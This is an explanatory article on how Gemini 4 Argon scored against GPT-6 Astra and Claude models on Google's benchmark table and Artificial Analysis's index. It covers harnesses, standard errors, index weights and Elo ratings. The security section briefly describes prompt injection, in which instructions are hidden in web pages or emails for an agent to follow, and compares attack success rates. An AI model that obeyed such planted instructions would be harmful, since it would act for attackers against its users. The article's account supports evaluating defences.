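# Gemini 4 Argon: benchmark results and independent rankings

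## Gemini 4 Argon, its rivals and how AI models are scored

Gemini 4 Argon is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text, code and other data and can then answer questions, write software or carry out longer jobs. Google announced it on 30 September 2026 and opened it to paying customers on 13 October. It was the first Gemini 4 model and, at its release, the most capable model Google had put on sale. In the company's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it as a model for coding, business knowledge work and defending computer systems.

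Much of that work is "agentic", meaning that the model works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a command line or a browser. Such tasks can be long, and Argon can write up to a million tokens of output, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and their makers charge by the token.

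Google published a table of 19 results with the announcement, and Argon had the best score outright on 13 of them. The same day, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Argon level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Much of this discrepancy comes from how the scores are produced.

### Release timeline

Google sells its Gemini models in different sizes. Flash models are small, fast and cheap, and the flagships were called Pro until Argon. The dates below for Gemini models come from Google's developer changelog, except for the date of the September announcement.

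| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, in preview |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, in preview |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| 13 August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra |
| 30 September 2026 | Google announces Argon and gives it to selected users |
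| 13 October 2026 | General release of Argon |

The gap at the top of the range was longer than Google had planned. In May its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the next major model would come in June (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Most observers took this to mean Gemini 3.5 Pro, but it did not arrive that month. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Google discarded internal candidates because they improved too little on Flash. In September the company dropped the model.

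Flash was easier to keep updating because a small model takes less computing power to modify, and Google was short of computing power. Several teams could also try out changes in parallel. But the small models could not keep Google's ranking up against its rivals' largest models. Shao reports that by early September, Google's highest-ranked model on Artificial Analysis's main index was Gemini 3.8 Flash, in tenth place.

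Google was by then well into training the next generation. Pichai told investors in July that competing at the frontier would take a much larger base model (the model after its first, general training) and conceded that Google was behind in coding. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) guessed, based on past releases, that Gemini 4 would launch in November or December. Google released Argon earlier, on 30 September, but only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It said others would get access "soon" but gave no date (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*).

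General release followed 13 days later. Developers got Argon through the paid tier of Google's API, which lets their programs send requests to a model. Subscribers to the AI Pro and Ultra plans got it in the Gemini app and in Search, according to Oberoi's *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (2026). The launch price was introductory and due to double after 30 November, according to Reuters' *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* (2026). During those 13 days, people without early access could read Argon's scores but could not run the model to check them.

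### The rival models

Five models from two companies recur in the comparisons. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models.

- GPT-6 Astra is the OpenAI flagship that went first to selected organisations and then to paying customers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.
- GPT-6.1 Sol is an OpenAI model from the last days of September, and a different thing from GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI scrapped over security problems.
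- Claude Opus 5.5 is the Anthropic model that stayed ahead of Argon on Artificial Analysis's index.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the Anthropic tier below Opus, came out within days of GPT-6.1 Sol.
- Claude Fable 5.1 is an Anthropic model that was already out when Astra arrived; Sriram (2026), in *'Best AI model in the…'*, singled it out as the one Astra was said to beat.

With releases this close together, a ranking depends a good deal on its date. A mid-September table would have included neither Sonnet 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol. Rankings also depend on who picked the tests. OpenAI's launch text, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* (2026), claimed the best results yet in software engineering, cybersecurity and professional work. Four weeks later, Google made similar claims for Argon.

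### From a set of tasks to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. DeepSWE, for example, gives a coding agent a short request and an existing body of code, and the agent has to turn the request into a working change. Shao reports that on version 1.1 of this test, Gemini 3.8 Flash on its "high" setting and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on "maximum" tied at a pass rate of roughly 74%.

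A model's score depends first on which tasks the test includes. A model can be strong on short code repairs and weak on long ones, so the mix of tasks favours some models over others. Developers can also train a model to do well on a known type of test, which raises its score more than its usefulness.

A model's score can also depend on the harness, the software around the model during a test. A language model by itself only produces text. The harness passes it the instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and ends the run at some limit of steps, time or money. Two versions of Google's Antigravity Agent, a ready-made coding agent for developers, show how much harnesses can differ. According to Google, the May 2026 version could edit a file only by rewriting all of it, and it had no search tool, so it had to search code with shell commands. The September version can replace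 a chosen range of lines and has two search tools. A model that must reproduce 2,000 lines to change one uses more tokens and has more chances to make a mistake. The same model could plausibly score differently on the same tasks with these two versions.

Models also differ in which harness suits them. In February, Google released a separate variant of Gemini 3.1 Pro that was better at choosing the tools a developer had supplied. If a company tests its own model in a harness tuned for that model and a rival's model in a generic one, the harness may account for part of the gap between the scores.

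The reasoning setting governs how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists levels including low, medium and high. Low reduces delay and cost, while high gives more careful reasoning but may take much longer. Each company defines its own levels, so "high" on a Google model and "maximum" on an Anthropic one are not on the same scale. The DeepSWE comparison above used one particular setting for each model, and either model might score differently at another.

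Next, someone has to grade the work. This can be fairly straightforward for code, because the grader runs automatic tests that the change either passes or fails. A legal memo has no such test, so testers usually write a list of criteria and have a person or another language model check the memo against it. The score then depends heavily on how strict the scoring rule is. A memo that meets 18 of 20 criteria scores 90% under a rule with partial credit, but zero under an all-or-nothing rule.

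Finally, the tester averages the results. The simplest average is the pass rate, the share of runs that succeed. Because a model's output varies from run to run, many testers let it attempt each task several times, and the score also depends on how they combine the attempts. If a model that solves a task half the time gets four independent tries, it will pass about 94% of the time when the tester keeps the best try, but its expected score is 50% when the tester averages all four.

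Many testers publish the cost per task beside the score, meaning the average usage fees they paid for one task. This cost depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price of each token. In the DeepSWE runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash used more tokens and more steps than Opus 5 but cost $2.36 per task against $11.84, because its tokens were much cheaper. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same token prices as Gemini 3.7 Flash, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost about 40% more per task at high reasoning because it wrote more and took more turns.

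### How far chance can move a pass rate

A benchmark is a sample. Its tasks stand in for all the similar tasks that the tester could have set, and with another draw the same model would have scored somewhat higher or lower. The standard error estimates how large that movement typically is. For a pass rate p measured on n independent tasks,

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model passes 74% of 100 tasks, p(1 − p) is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.192. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. If the tester repeatedly drew fresh sets of 100 such tasks, about two thirds of the results would fall within 4.4 points of the model's true rate, and about 95% within 8.8 points. A reported 74% on a test of this size is therefore compatible with a true rate of roughly 65% to 83%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root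 of n, halving it requires four times as many tasks.

The difference between two models' scores includes the error in both. If two models each score about 74% on separate sets of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be luck. In practice, both models are usually tested on the same tasks, and tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than this. In the DeepSWE case, the two models' reported error ranges overlapped, and their pass rates were too close to rank either one first.

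In the formula, 100 tasks run five times each still count as 100 tasks, not 500, because repeats average out the model's own variability but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The standard error also covers only chance variation. A badly matched harness or a faulty answer key shifts every run in the same direction, and adding tasks will not reveal the error.

### Composite indexes and their weights

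Dozens of benchmarks are in use, so testers often combine several results into a composite index, which is a weighted average such as Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The weights reflect the testers' view of how much each ability matters, and different weights can change which model ranks first. The invented example below shows this with two models and two benchmarks.

| | Coding | Knowledge | Index, weights 50/50 | Index, weights 70/30 |
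|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 65 | 71 |
| Model B | 70 | 64 | 67 | 68.2 |

With equal weights, Model B leads by 2 points. If coding counts for 70% of the total, Model A scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71 and leads by 2.8. The order flips where coding carries about 58% of the weight, and a tester can't determine from the scores alone whether the weight should be above or below that.

The weights can also shift unintentionally. If the tester keeps a plain average but adds a second coding benchmark, on which both models score as they did on the first, coding makes up two thirds of the index and Model A wins by 70 to 68. Any revision of an index can have a similar effect, so scores from different versions belong on separate lists. Artificial Analysis first scored Argon on version 4.3.2 of its index and had moved to version 5 by late October.

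If one model beats another on every benchmark in the index, it will rank higher under any positive weights. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if each beats the other on at least one benchmark.

### Elo ratings

Some rankings dispense with pass marks. A judge sees two models' work on the same task and picks the better piece, and after many such contests the tester gives each model an Elo rating, by a method that comes from chess. The ratings are set up so that the gap between two of them predicts how often one side wins. If a model's rating is d points above its opponent's, its expected win rate is

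1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, so the formula gives 1/1.562, or about 0.64. The higher-rated model should win about 64 contests in 100, counting a tie as half a win. The formula gives 50% for no gap, about 53% for 20 points and about 91% for 400 points.

A 20-point lead, which may separate several places on a leaderboard, gives the higher-rated model only slightly better than even odds in any single contest. Only the gaps between ratings matter, since adding 500 points to every model's rating wouldn't change the predictions. A rating of 1,500 on one leaderboard therefore can't be compared with 1,500 on another, where the opponents, tasks and judges' tastes are different.

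## Google's case: the best score alone on 13 of 19 tests

Google's case for Argon is mostly about breadth. In Google's comparison, Argon scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 13 of 19 tests, in areas as different as law, finance, software, biology, mathematics and long videos. Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a summary of Google's release post, also lists Argon first on the Vals Index, a composite score from an outside testing firm.

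Luck can't easily explain 13 first places. If four models were equally good and the winner of each row were random, each model would finish first on about five of 19 rows, and a given model would win 13 or more in about one of every 12,000 such tables. But the rows aren't independent. Some overlap in subject, since the Vals Index covers finance and a finance test from the same firm has its own row. Google also chose which tests to show. The count is therefore good evidence that Argon scores higher than these three rivals on most of the tests Google picked, but weaker evidence about tests it left out.

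Google also reports gains from its own use of the model. According to Newsroom America, engineers working with Argon in Antigravity increased agentic code submissions by more than 35%, while rollbacks (changes that someone later has to undo) fell by nearly a third. The Chrome team used Argon to separate the core code for handling web pages from an old folder of roughly 6 million lines, and finished months of restructuring in weeks. Google credits Argon with a 2.3-fold speedup of xTB, a quantum chemistry package.

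The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜's *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026) lists further examples. Argon rewrote 32,000 lines of libgav1, a video decoder, in safe Rust, a form of the programming language that prevents many memory errors. The new code ran 2.7 times as fast as the earlier Rust version and gave the same output. Argon also analysed performance data from across Google's data centres and fixed problems that had been taking up more than 300 tebibytes of memory.

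These examples come from real work, which benchmarks only imitate, and some are easy to check, such as whether a rewritten decoder gives the same output as the original. But none of them compares Argon with a rival, so Google's case that Argon is better than other models depends on the table. A team using Opus 5.5 or Astra might have got similar speedups, and Google had every reason to pick its best examples for a product announcement.

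### The rows and their scores

Together, press accounts name 15 of the table's 19 rows. Most of the scores below come from 字母榜 and Actu Alt Plus' *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark* (2026), a French breakdown of the table by type of use. Higher scores are better except on the Gray Swan test, which measures the share of attacks that succeed. A dash marks a score missing from the coverage.

| Test | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Best score |
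|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Office work** | | | | |
| Vals Index | 68.9 | – | 67.0 | Argon |
| AutomationBench | 51.3 | 41.4 | 42.5 | Argon |
| Vals Finance Agent v2 | 65.4 | – | 56 to 63 | Argon |
| Harvey Legal Agent | 19.6 | 5.4 | 6.7 at most | Argon |
| **Coding** | | | | |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 74.2 | Argon |
| Vibe Code Bench | 91.9 | about 89.8 | 87 to 90.3 | Argon |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 62 to 65.4 | Astra |
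| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.4 | 58.2 | 66.4 | Opus 5.5 |
| **Science** | | | | |
| LABBench 2 | – | – | – | Argon |
| RiemannBench | – | – | – | Argon |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 57.6 | 68.1 | – | Astra |
| **Long documents and video** | | | | |
| GraphWalks, 256,000 to 1 million tokens | 84.2 | 71.8 | – | Argon |
| LVBench | 91.7 | – | – | Argon |
| **Security** | | | | |
| CWE-bench v1 | 68 | 68 | below 68 | Argon and Astra |
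| Gray Swan prompt injection | 0.7 | 8.5 | – | Argon |

The ranges and the "about" figure are calculated from Actu Alt Plus's category averages. For example, Astra's four coding scores average 71.9, so they total about 287.6. Subtracting the three known scores leaves about 89.8 for Vibe Code Bench. Two of Opus 5.5's coding scores are unknown, but the rival scores that Argon and Astra beat limit both.

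Going by the totals, Argon won two of the four unnamed rows, and Astra and Opus 5.5 won one each. The coverage gives no individual scores for Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 led none of the 19 rows, since Argon, Astra and Opus 5.5 account for all the top scores.

### Office work

Google's case is strongest on office work, where Argon won all four tests. Its narrowest lead was 1.9 points over Opus 5.5 on the Vals Index, which combines tests in areas such as finance, coding, law and tax.

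AutomationBench comes from Zapier, whose software connects business applications. It tests whether a model can carry out a business process from start to finish. Argon led Opus 5.5 by 8.8 points and Astra by 9.9. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, AutomationBench-AA, and Argon came first there too, with 78%. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, but first place in an outside run makes it less likely that Google's lead came from a favourable set-up.

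Vals Finance Agent tests financial research. Argon scored 65.4, and the averages put Opus 5.5 somewhere between 2 and 10 points behind.

Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, has a test made of legal tasks. Argon scored 19.6, almost three times the best rival's 6.7 and the largest relative lead among the known results. But it still earned less than a fifth of the available marks, so a lawyer could not expect it to complete this kind of work unaided.

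Argon averages 51.3 over the four tests, against 43.0 for Opus 5.5. Roughly two thirds of that gap comes from the finance and legal tests. The Vals Index, which Google included in its headline claims, contributes very little to the gap.

### Coding

Argon won two of the four coding tests. On DeepSWE, which tests changes to existing code, it led Opus 5.5 by 3.7 points. On Vibe Code Bench, which requires a model to build a working web application from a plain-language description, Argon scored 91.9 and the best rival scored 90.3.

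Argon lost the other two by much more. On FrontierSWE, which consists of long, difficult engineering projects, it finished 10.5 points behind Astra and, going by the averages, at least 7 points behind Opus 5.5. Terminal-Bench tests models on command-line jobs such as installing software, repairing a broken system or processing data. Argon finished 9 points behind Opus 5.5 there and slightly behind Astra.

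Argon therefore comes last of these three models on average, although it won as many coding tests as Astra and Opus 5.5 put together. Actu Alt Plus gives the averages as 73.3 for Opus 5.5, 71.9 for Astra and 70.6 for Argon. An average of four tests can depend heavily on one of them, so it is worth leaving out each test in turn:

| Average of coding tests | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
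| All four | 70.6 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Without DeepSWE | 68.1 | 71.2 | 73.0 |
| Without Vibe Code Bench | 63.4 | 65.9 | 67.6 to 68.7 |
| Without FrontierSWE | 75.7 | 74.0 | 75.9 to 77.0 |
| Without Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 74.9 | 76.5 | 75.6 |

Argon doesn't reach first place in any of these versions. It gets closest when FrontierSWE is removed, where it passes Astra and may be only a fraction of a point behind Opus 5.5. Removing Terminal-Bench instead puts Astra in first place, ahead of Opus 5.5.

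Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 4 itself and got 57% for Argon and 59% for Astra, both within a point of Google's figures. It got 60% for Opus 5.5, more than 6 points below the score in Google's table. With these scores in place of Google's, the averages are 72.1 for Astra, 71.7 for Opus 5.5 and 70.5 for Argon. Argon is still third, but the three models are now within 2 points of each other.

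Gaps this small could be due to chance. If Vibe Code Bench had 100 tasks and each model faced a different set, the standard error of the difference between two models near 91% would be about 4 points, so a 1.6-point lead could easily be chance. For two models near 60% on a test of the same size, the standard error would be about 7 points, which would put Argon's 10.5-point loss on FrontierSWE at one and a half standard errors. These errors would be smaller if the models shared tasks. Still, the safest reading of the coding rows is that all three models are close overall, with Argon weaker on the longest projects and at the command line.

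### Science

Argon scored highest on LABBench 2, which tests practical biology research skills such as finding information in papers and working with protocols and DNA sequences, and on RiemannBench, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It lost to Astra by 10.5 points on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific computing at the command line.

Astra has the best average in the category, according to Actu Alt Plus, so its lead on Terminal-Bench Science must have outweighed its deficits on the other tests. If these three tests make up the whole category, Argon's leads over Astra on LABBench 2 and RiemannBench total less than 10.5 points. Terminal-Bench Science is at version 0.1, which suggests that it is at an early stage and that its makers may still change the tasks a good deal.

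Two of Argon's three identified losses are on Terminal-Bench tests. Both could come from a single weakness in command-line work, which would then appear twice in the table. 字母榜 reads the losses more broadly, as a sign that Argon has not caught up on tasks that need sustained operation and execution. That fits FrontierSWE, but Argon led on DeepSWE and AutomationBench, which also require many steps, so task length alone doesn't seem to explain the losses.

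### Long documents and video

GraphWalks tests whether a model can use all of a very long text. The text lists the links between points in a network, and the model has to answer questions such as which points are a given number of steps from a starting point. Each step may depend on a link hundreds of thousands of tokens away from the last, so finding one passage isn't enough. On texts of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, Argon scored 84.2 and Astra scored 71.8.

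This is one of the clearer leads in the table, and it matters for jobs such as checking a large contract archive or following a function through a big codebase. But GraphWalks is an artificial test with explicit links and exact answers, whereas a contract archive contains vague wording and contradictions. A high score shows that the model can follow connections across a long text, which is necessary for such work but may not be enough.

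Argon scored 91.7 on LVBench, which asks questions about long videos. 智东西's *谷歌反击！Gemini 4 Argon性能比肩Astra，成本仅60%* (2026) reports that Argon beat Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on this test, but doesn't give their scores. Actu Alt Plus also ranks Argon first for images, so one or both of the unnamed tests that Argon won may be image tests.

### Security

The security partners who got Argon first, through a Google programme called Fairwind, received a version without the usual cybersecurity guardrails, so that it would refuse fewer legitimate requests. Argon and Astra tied at 68% on CWE-bench, the test closest to one of Argon's main selling points. 智东西 describes it as a test of repairing vulnerabilities, and it is named after the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software security flaws. 智东西 also reports that, on an internal Google benchmark, Argon found several kinds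 of security flaw in complex code covering 20 programming languages.

The Gray Swan row measures how well a model resists prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow them. Attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against Argon, the lowest rate of the models compared, and 8.5% of the time against Astra.

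That is a large difference for a company that wants an agent to read its mail. It doesn't make Argon safe to run unsupervised on hostile text, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why the counts differ

Reports of Google's results give Argon 12, 13 or 14 wins out of 18 or 19 tests. Part of the confusion probably arose because readers had to count rows in an image to get a total. Google's text refers to the rivals only as "other frontier models", and their names appear only in images, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), a machine-written audit that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as its judge.

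| Who counted | Rows | Argon's result |
|---|---|---|
| The Stochastic Parrot | 19 | 13 alone, 1 tied, 5 behind |
| Actu Alt Plus | 19 | 14 first places |
| Mashable, as The Stochastic Parrot reports it | 18 | 14 top scores |
| 字母榜 | 18 | 12 alone, 1 tied, 5 behind |

Google put the best score on each test in bold. Argon has 14 bold scores, but one is a tie on CWE-bench, so it has the best score alone on 13 tests.

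Mashable's total doesn't add up. The Stochastic Parrot found that both counts had Argon behind on the same five rows, and 14 top scores plus five losses make 19 rows. Mashable most likely missed a row when counting.

字母榜's numbers are consistent: 12 wins for Argon, one tie, three wins for Astra and two for Opus 5.5 make 18. The only difference from The Stochastic Parrot's count is one fewer win for Argon. 字母榜 was counting the results Google published in September, while both counts of 19 rows are of the table published with the general release on 13 October. Either 字母榜 overlooked a row or treated two results on one benchmark as a single test, or Google added a row in between and Argon won it.

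An added row would fit the dates. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates Argon's model card, the document that describes how the company built and evaluated the model, to 13 October, so at least some of the documentation was new or revised that day. There is no sign that Google revised any existing scores. Seven of Argon's scores, including three of its five losses, appear in both 字母榜's article of 1 October and Actu Alt Plus' article of 14 October, and all seven are identical. The number of losses is also the same in both articles.

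### Margins and head-to-head results

A count of wins gives a 1.6-point lead the same weight as a 12.9-point lead. Three of Argon's wins, on the Vals Index, DeepSWE and Vibe Code Bench, were by less than 4 points. If these had gone the other way, Argon would have had the best score alone on 10 tests instead of 13, though it would have looked almost as capable. Its three identified losses were all by 9 points or more.

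Points are also a flawed measure, and no single number can show how much better one model is across such different tests. On Vibe Code Bench, Argon led by only 1.6 points, 91.9 to 90.3, but its shortfall from a perfect score was about a sixth smaller. The office average has a similar weakness because it counts a point on Harvey's very hard legal test the same as a point on the Vals Index.

A direct comparison is more useful than a count of first places for choosing between two models. Argon scored higher than Astra on at least 13 of the 19 rows and tied with it on one. Astra scored higher on at least four: the three rows it won, plus Terminal-Bench 4.0, which counts as a win for Opus 5.5 in the totals. It is unclear which model scored higher on the remaining row.

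Argon beat Opus 5.5 on at least 14 of the 19 tests. These were the 13 where it had the best score alone and CWE-bench, where it tied with another model and Opus 5.5 scored lower. Opus 5.5 was ahead on at least three, including FrontierSWE, and the order on the other two is unknown. Argon therefore has a good record against each rival individually, which supports Google's claim of breadth. Based on Google's own figures, a company buying a model mainly for long programming jobs would still have reason to prefer Opus 5.5 or Astra.

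## Artificial Analysis's case: level with GPT-6 Astra, behind Claude Opus 5.5

Artificial Analysis's first scores for Argon were less favorable than Google's table. It gave Argon 53 out of 100 on its Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-6 Astra and 5 points below Claude Opus 5.5. Even so, Artificial Analysis said Google was once again one of the top three labs.

These were the main scores in early October, with the newer models at their highest reasoning settings:

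| Model | Company | Intelligence Index 4.3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 52 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 30 |

Argon beat Google's previous large model by 23 points and its best Flash model by 12.

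### The ten tests in the index

Version 4.3.2 of the index is a weighted average of ten tests. The weights below come from Artificial Analysis' 7 September announcement of version 4.3. They also apply to 4.3.2, because the two small updates in between changed only the judges and how Elo ratings are calculated.

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
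| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many source files | 15% | Yes |
| GDPval-AA | Typical work from 44 occupations | 10% | No |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business processes across several applications | 5% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line jobs | 10% | No |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | No |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not guessing | 15% | Yes |
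| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 10% | No |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5% | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 10% | No |
| CritPt | Research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |

Artificial Analysis wrote some of these tests, including AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience. Others come from companies such as OpenAI (GDPval), Zapier (AutomationBench) and Surge AI (GDP.pdf), or from academic groups. Artificial Analysis runs all ten and gives every model the same instructions and tools within each test, so no model gets a harness tuned by its own maker.

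Programs check the results on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench, but a language model does at least some of the grading on most of the other tests. Artificial Analysis says AA-Briefcase uses panels of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce any bias judges have towards models from their own family.

Private tests carry 45% of the index's weight, which limits how much a company can gain by training on public questions. Artificial Analysis' page for Argon, *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, marked the public test SciCode and the partly private CritPt as "under review". Together they made up a fifth of the index.

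Artificial Analysis works with the companies it ranks. It scored Argon when only selected users could run the model, so Google must have given it early access. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reports a similar arrangement with Anthropic for Fable 5.1. Early access doesn't by itself bias the scores, but the first scores describe a pre-release model, which the company can still change.

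### Third among labs, eighth among models

The top-three verdict is based on each lab's best model. Anthropic was first with 58, and Google and OpenAI tied for second with 53. "One of the top three" therefore slightly understates Google's position, although Google was closer to the labs below it than to Anthropic.

A few weeks earlier, on 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.AI. SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, and Moonshot and Z.AI are Chinese companies known for Kimi and GLM. Meta was third, and its best model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 48 when version 4.3 of the index came out three days later. Argon scored 5 points higher, which moved Google past four companies.

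The word "back" refers to January, when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 50, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Rivals moved ahead over the summer while Google was releasing Flash models. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) describes a week in July when SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot all released new flagships, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 debuted in third place among all models.

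Argon ranked much lower on its own page, at eighth of 223. That ranking covers only models that cost more than $1 per million tokens on a blend of input and output prices, and Artificial Analysis lists different reasoning settings of the same model separately. Only four other models in the table above scored at least as high as Argon, so some of the seven entries ahead of it were probably lower settings of those models.

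A lab's rank shows how close it is to the frontier, and one good model is enough to raise it. But someone choosing a model has no reason to care that three of the best belong to one company. For them, the most useful result in the table is that two models were clearly ahead of Argon and three others were about level with it.

GPT-6.1 Sol counts as level with Gemini 4 Argon because a 1-point gap on this index means very little. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so a score of 57% has a standard error of about 6 points. The test has a 10% weight, so it alone adds about 0.6 points of uncertainty to the index, before counting the other nine tests. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 5-point gap to Opus 5.5.

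Moonshot had probably also overtaken Google already on version 4.3 of the index, the version that produced the top-three verdict. In late October, Artificial Analysis reported that the gap on that version between the leader and the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download and run) had been 3 points. Opus 5.5 led with 58, so the best open-weights model must have scored about 55. That model was most likely Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro.

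### Business processes and command-line jobs

Argon's best result was on AutomationBench-AA, which consists of 657 workflows in areas such as finance, sales and customer support. The model works in simulated versions of programs like Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The score for each task is the share of its objectives that the model completes, but breaking any of the task's guardrails reduces the score to zero.

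Argon scored 78%, ahead of Sonnet 5.5 at 71% and Astra at 68.5%. With this many tasks, the standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 2.4 points, so Argon's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tasks are private, so Google is unlikely to have trained on them.

Argon's 78% includes partial credit, so it is higher than the share of workflows that Argon finished. Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit, but it completed every objective without breaking a guardrail on only 41.6% of workflows. Google's table gives Astra almost the same score on AutomationBench, 41.4, which suggests that Google used the stricter measure. Argon scored 51.3 in that table. A business could therefore expect Argon to get something wrong or leave something out in about half of these workflows, which is still fewer than with the other models.

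Argon passed 57% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, 2 points behind Astra, 3 behind Opus 5.5 and 7 behind Sonnet 5.5. Google's previous large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, passed only about 4%.

The gaps between Argon and its rivals are small. On a test of 66 tasks, two points is little more than one task, and Sonnet's 7-point lead is fewer than five. A developer who does a lot of command-line work has some reason to try Sonnet 5.5 first, but these scores give almost no basis for choosing between Argon and Astra.

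### Office projects: strong content, weaker presentation

AA-Briefcase has the largest weight of any test that produces a single score. It simulates business projects that last several weeks and gives the model files an employee would have, such as spreadsheets, Slack messages, interview transcripts and board papers. The model has no internet access and gets up to 500 turns per task to produce finished files, such as a report or a financial model.

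Artificial Analysis grades this work in three ways:

- A judge checks the files against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, which gives a rubric pass rate.
- A judge compares two models' files and picks the one with the better analysis.
- A judge compares them again for presentation.

The two sets of comparisons produce Elo ratings. Artificial Analysis converts the rubric results to the same scale, then combines all three. It sets the scale by giving OpenAI's older GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning, a rating of 1000.

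Argon's combined rating was 1494. Its rubric pass rate of 65% was the highest the firm had recorded, meaning it included more of the required content than any other model. It rated 1576 for analysis but only 1308 for presentation, because the judges often preferred the look of its rivals' files.

An analyst who wants the right figures from a thousand files may not care about the layout. A consultant who has to send the result to a client would probably need to spend time improving it, or might be better off with Sonnet 5.5, which led this test in late October with a rating of 1812. By then Argon's rating was 1483. If the combined ratings work like ordinary Elo ratings, the 329-point gap means Argon would win about 13 of 100 contests against Sonnet.

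One weakness of this test is that its judges are language models, which may rate how professional a slide looks differently than a client would. The 91 tasks also come from only four business scenarios, so a model that happens to suit one scenario does better on many tasks at once.

To include AA-Briefcase in the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's Elo rating and divides the result by 2000, so Argon's 1494 becomes 49.7%. A difference of 100 Elo points changes the test score by 5 points and, because the test has a weight of 15%, the index by 0.75 points. The gap between Argon and Sonnet on this test is worth about 2.5 index points.

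That is most of Sonnet's 3-point lead over Argon in the overall ranking. Sonnet gains another 0.7 points from Terminal-Bench and loses about 0.35 on AutomationBench-AA, so the other seven tests together add nearly the same amount to each model's total. The calculation is approximate because ratings change as new models are added. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase rating it uses in a model's total, while the rating on its website can still change.

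### Knowledge and guessing

AA-Omniscience tests models on thousands of factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models can't look anything up, but they can decline to answer. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining scores zero. The overall score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gets as many questions wrong as right scores zero.

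The hallucination rate has a different base. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined. If a is the percentage of correct answers and h is the hallucination rate as a fraction,

score = a − h × (100 − a)

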